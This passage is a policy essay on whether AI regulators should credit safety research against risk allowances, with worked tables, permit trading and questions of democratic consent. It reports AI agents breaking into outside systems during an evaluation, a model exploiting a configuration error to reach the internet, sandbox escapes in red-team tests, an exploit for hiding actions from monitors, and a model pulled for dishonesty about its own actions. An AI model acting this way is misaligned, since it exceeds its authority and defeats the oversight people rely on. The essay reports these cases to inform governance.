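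A company that writes its own limits can choose weaker ones. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published safety framework, which gives a company some reason to promise less. They found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" when discussing a pause, and that several measure risk relative to competitors, so one company's lapse can loosen another's standard.

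A regulator could keep a developer doing safety research without offering credit. The AI Futures Project would require companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on it, starting at about 5% and rising to perhaps 25%, and to publish the results and most of the code. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would then fund the work alone and share the benefit with its rivals. Under such a rule, a developer over its limit would have to do safety research without earning any risk allowance in return. It could still dispute the estimate or leave.

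### What companies did after stopping

Nobody has run a crediting scheme for AI risk. The nearest evidence comes from 2026, when companies stopped work and restarted it under conditions they had set themselves, or changed those conditions.

Anthropic once pledged to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its safeguards (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)), but it dropped the pledge in its February 2026 policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In August it said that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). The policy change fits the worry that strict rules drive developers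 away, since Anthropic dropped the pledge once competition made it harder to keep. But Anthropic could change its pledge on its own, so the change is weak evidence of how it would behave under a law.

OpenAI paused the use or training of its models several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how the company had suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after failures that its tests had missed. It restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring. The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned training run stayed on hold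 while the company used smaller runs to gather more evidence that the models behaved as intended. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

Twenty-three days later, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. The company then set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

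Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported that in a pilot review earlier in the year they found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

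In each case OpenAI restarted because it judged its safeguards good enough for the work ahead. None of the published accounts describes a deduction for the risk it had already run, so these pauses resemble an allowance that renews after an inspection by the company itself. If a regulator had granted credit on 28 August for better isolation from the internet, it would have seen a model get past the barriers within a month, though OpenAI says it contained the incident.

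The evidence is mixed on whether expecting a quick restart made OpenAI less careful beforehand, and any answer is an inference. The pauses were short, at 11 days and two weeks. But OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards brought great cost and delays, and that monitoring alone takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it. Ideally this would be a safety case, a reasoned argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". Under the proposal, according to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague from another team writes a dissent, each senior reviewer can veto the run,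 and OpenAI must have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new flaw undermines the case. By November OpenAI had a safety review before each stage of development, described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and trained its frontier models without live internet access.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing the whole industry. He proposed outside evaluators inside companies, coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The extra time can lower later risk if companies use it for safety work, but none of the three steps involves a running total of risk. Companies can also build up progress during a pause. The AI Futures Project warns that a company might generate training data to use afterwards, and that its staff would keep making models more efficient. A regulator should therefore not give credit merely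 for time spent paused.

### Six rules for granting credit

A regulator could grant no credit at all, or it could grant some and attach conditions. Each rule prevents a different abuse:

| Rule | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No credit | Running risk now in the hope of earning it back | A developer over its limit has little reason to improve or stay |
| Credit only after assessors verify a gain | Payment for research that fails | Developers may still overshoot if they expect to pass |
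| A discount for uncertainty | Full payment for a gain that turns out smaller | Real gains that are hard to measure earn too little |
| Expiry when a stronger model arrives | Covering a new model with an old model's gain | Long-lasting research loses some of its reward |
| No borrowing against promised research | Running risk on the strength of work nobody has done | Rivals outside the scheme need not wait |
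| A dated obligation | Putting the promised research off for ever | The developer runs the risk before it does the research |

A regulator that gives credit only for verified gains in effect also bans borrowing, unless it lets developers exceed their limits while assessors are still checking. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting a higher standard for resuming work than for stopping it, so that a model has to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed. That would help against developers that fix only the behaviour the test caught.

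The discount works like a safety margin. Suppose a developer claims to have cut its yearly risk from 2.5% to 0.5%, and a regulator is willing to accept another 0.5%. If the regulator took the claim at face value, it would allow a year of work. If it counts only half of the claimed reduction, it treats the yearly risk as 1.5% and allows four months. Those four months carry a risk of about 0.17% if the claim is true, and the full 0.5% the regulator accepted if only half of the reduction is real.

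There is recent evidence for the expiry rule. In OpenAI's tests with decoy targets, its GPT-5.6 Sol model tried to reach systems outside its task 56% of the time, and the newer Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date". Within a month it had scrapped the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse than Astra on honesty about its own actions and on staying within its authority, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Credit for Astra's good behaviour should not have covered GPT-6.1. But if a monitoring system works on both models, assessors could renew its credit after testing it on the new one.

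OpenAI's leaders have proposed industry rules that would nearly ban borrowing. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits on capability that developers would not cross until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he did not specify the milestone or who would verify it. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, proposed limits that would move as confidence in safety methods grew, with developers showing adequate safeguards before passing each threshold (People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence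 to preserve human control*). Under these proposals a safety gain would allow developers to build stronger models, but nobody would add up the risk they had taken along the way.

### A developer at 2.5%

Suppose a developer has a 2% allowance for three years and runs a 2.5% risk in the first. If it carries on as before, each of the next two years will also carry 2.5%. It proposes a year of safety research that, if it works, will cut the yearly risk of development to 0.5%. A year of research without development carries a 0.1% risk from the models already in use, and stopping everything carries none. The table runs the case through three of the rules:

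| Rule | Second year | Third year | Total risk if the research works | Total risk if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | The developer stops | It remains stopped | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Credit after a verified gain | Research only, 0.1% | Development at 0.5% if the research worked, otherwise it stops | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| Dated obligation | Development at 2.5% alongside the research | Development at 0.5% if the research worked, otherwise it stops | 5.4% | 4.9% |

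No rule gets the total back to 2%. The dated obligation does worst because it lets the developer run a second dangerous year before anyone knows whether the research has worked. If the research fails and nobody enforces the stop, the developer carries on at 2.5% and the total reaches 7.3%. Delay is less of a problem for a carbon removal obligation, since removing a tonne 30 years late still takes it out of the atmosphere.

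Granting no credit looks safest in the table only because the table assumes that the developer obeys. Suppose there are two kinds of developer. The first would have kept to 2% if overshooting meant stopping for good, but overshoots because credit is on offer. The second would have overshot anyway and, with no way back, would have left the scheme and ended at 7.3%. If the research works, credit after a verified gain brings both to 3.1%, which raises the first kind's risk by 1.1 percentage points and lowers the second's by 4.2. Credit therefore lowers average risk if more than about one developer in five is of the second kind. For the dated obligation, the threshold is nearly two in three.

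Nobody knows the real proportions, and a regulator can change them. Under the verified-gain rule, the developer gives up a year of development, which makes overshooting less attractive. In the earlier launch example, the developer would wait instead of launching if the compulsory pause cost it more than $0.8 billion. This seems to be the best way to offer credit without much temptation to overshoot, provided that the pause is long enough to be costly and the regulator actually imposes it.

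### Tradable permits for computing power

The published design closest to a credit scheme is a system of tradable permits for computing power. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article by Christoph, proposes that a regulator cap the computing power available for the most dangerous training runs in each period and let developers trade permits within the cap. The number of permits a run needs would depend on independent safety evaluations. A developer with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same amount of computing, so safety work would save it money.

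Suppose the regulator issues 100 permits and estimates that 100 units of computing at ordinary safety carry a 2% risk. A developer rated twice as safe needs half a permit per unit, so it could buy all the permits and use 200 units, and the total risk would still be 2%. Trade doesn't change the total as long as the ratings are right. If the developer's computing really carries only a fifth less risk per unit than ordinary computing, its 200 units carry a risk of about 3.2%. Trading makes such errors matter more, because a developer with too generous a rating gets more computing out of each permit and can outbid the others.

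The scheme rewards safety only in future work. A developer that has used its permits can't get them back by improving, which avoids the false refund. But if the regulator issues the same number of permits every year, it limits only the yearly rate of risk, not the total.

Christoph recognizes limits to the comparison with carbon. Computing power is not itself a harm, and developers might split large training runs into smaller ones to stay below the threshold. The European Union's carbon market, his model, began with too many permits and a price crash, although the emissions it covers have since fallen by roughly 47%. Regulators had time to tighten that cap, but a regulator that issued too many permits for dangerous AI might not get the chance to correct its mistake.

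### Earning back or granting anew

A public authority can let a developer continue after an overshoot by setting a new allowance, without pretending that the developer has earned anything back. For the developer at 2.5% whose research has worked, it might approve the 0.1% research year and a 0.5% year of development, which would raise the limit for the three years from 2% to 3.1%.

If the regulator instead recorded the same decision as credit, it could value the safety gain at 1.1 percentage points and reduce the first year's entry from 2.5% to 1.4%. The next two years together add 0.6%, so the account closes at the 2.0% limit. The developer does the same work and people face the same danger, but anyone who reads this second ledger will believe that the limit held.

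Granting a fresh allowance can be reasonable, for example if the work promises large medical benefits or if stopping would let a more reckless rival take the lead. But if regulators grant one after every overshoot, developers will come to expect it and will again be tempted to take more risk, even without any formal credit. Economists call this a soft budget constraint, a term first used for state-owned firms that overspent because they knew the government would rescue them.

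The authority can weaken that expectation by not reserving the new allowance for the developer that overshot. If it decides that another 0.6% risk is worth running, it can offer the allowance to whichever developer can do the most good with it. This won't always work, since the developer that overshot may be the only one able to do the job, or the one with the best safety team.

### Who may decide for the people exposed

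The reviewers with vetoes under OpenAI's guidelines are its own executives, such as the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety. Their veto is useful for stopping a run, but it gives them no authority to accept more risk on behalf of everyone else. OpenAI has said something similar about AI that improves itself without human direction. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that, according to the company, the decision to proceed must depend on people's ability to keep control and on "informed democratic choices".

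Alaga and Schuett list others who could decide when paused work resumes, including developers acting jointly, an outside auditor and a regulator that takes the auditor's advice. They find a single auditor for all companies especially promising, because companies might accept it and it would apply the same tests to everyone. They also think democratic institutions need a role if the dangers are serious.

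Letting a developer resume work after an overshoot requires judging whether its work has become safer and whether people should bear another 0.6% risk. Auditors are well placed to judge the first, but the second depends on what people are willing to risk, and an auditor has no more right than a company to decide that for them. An elected legislature has a better claim. It could set the total allowance in advance and require a public vote to raise it. This would also make a fresh allowance harder to get, so developers would be less tempted to count on one.

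A legislature represents only its own country, though, and an extinction would kill people in every country. Even together, the United States and China would represent only about a fifth of the people exposed. Governments may also accept danger for national advantage, much as companies do for profit. Christoph would spend some of the money from permit auctions on auditors and testing in countries that lack them, so that those countries could at least check the risks that others impose on them.
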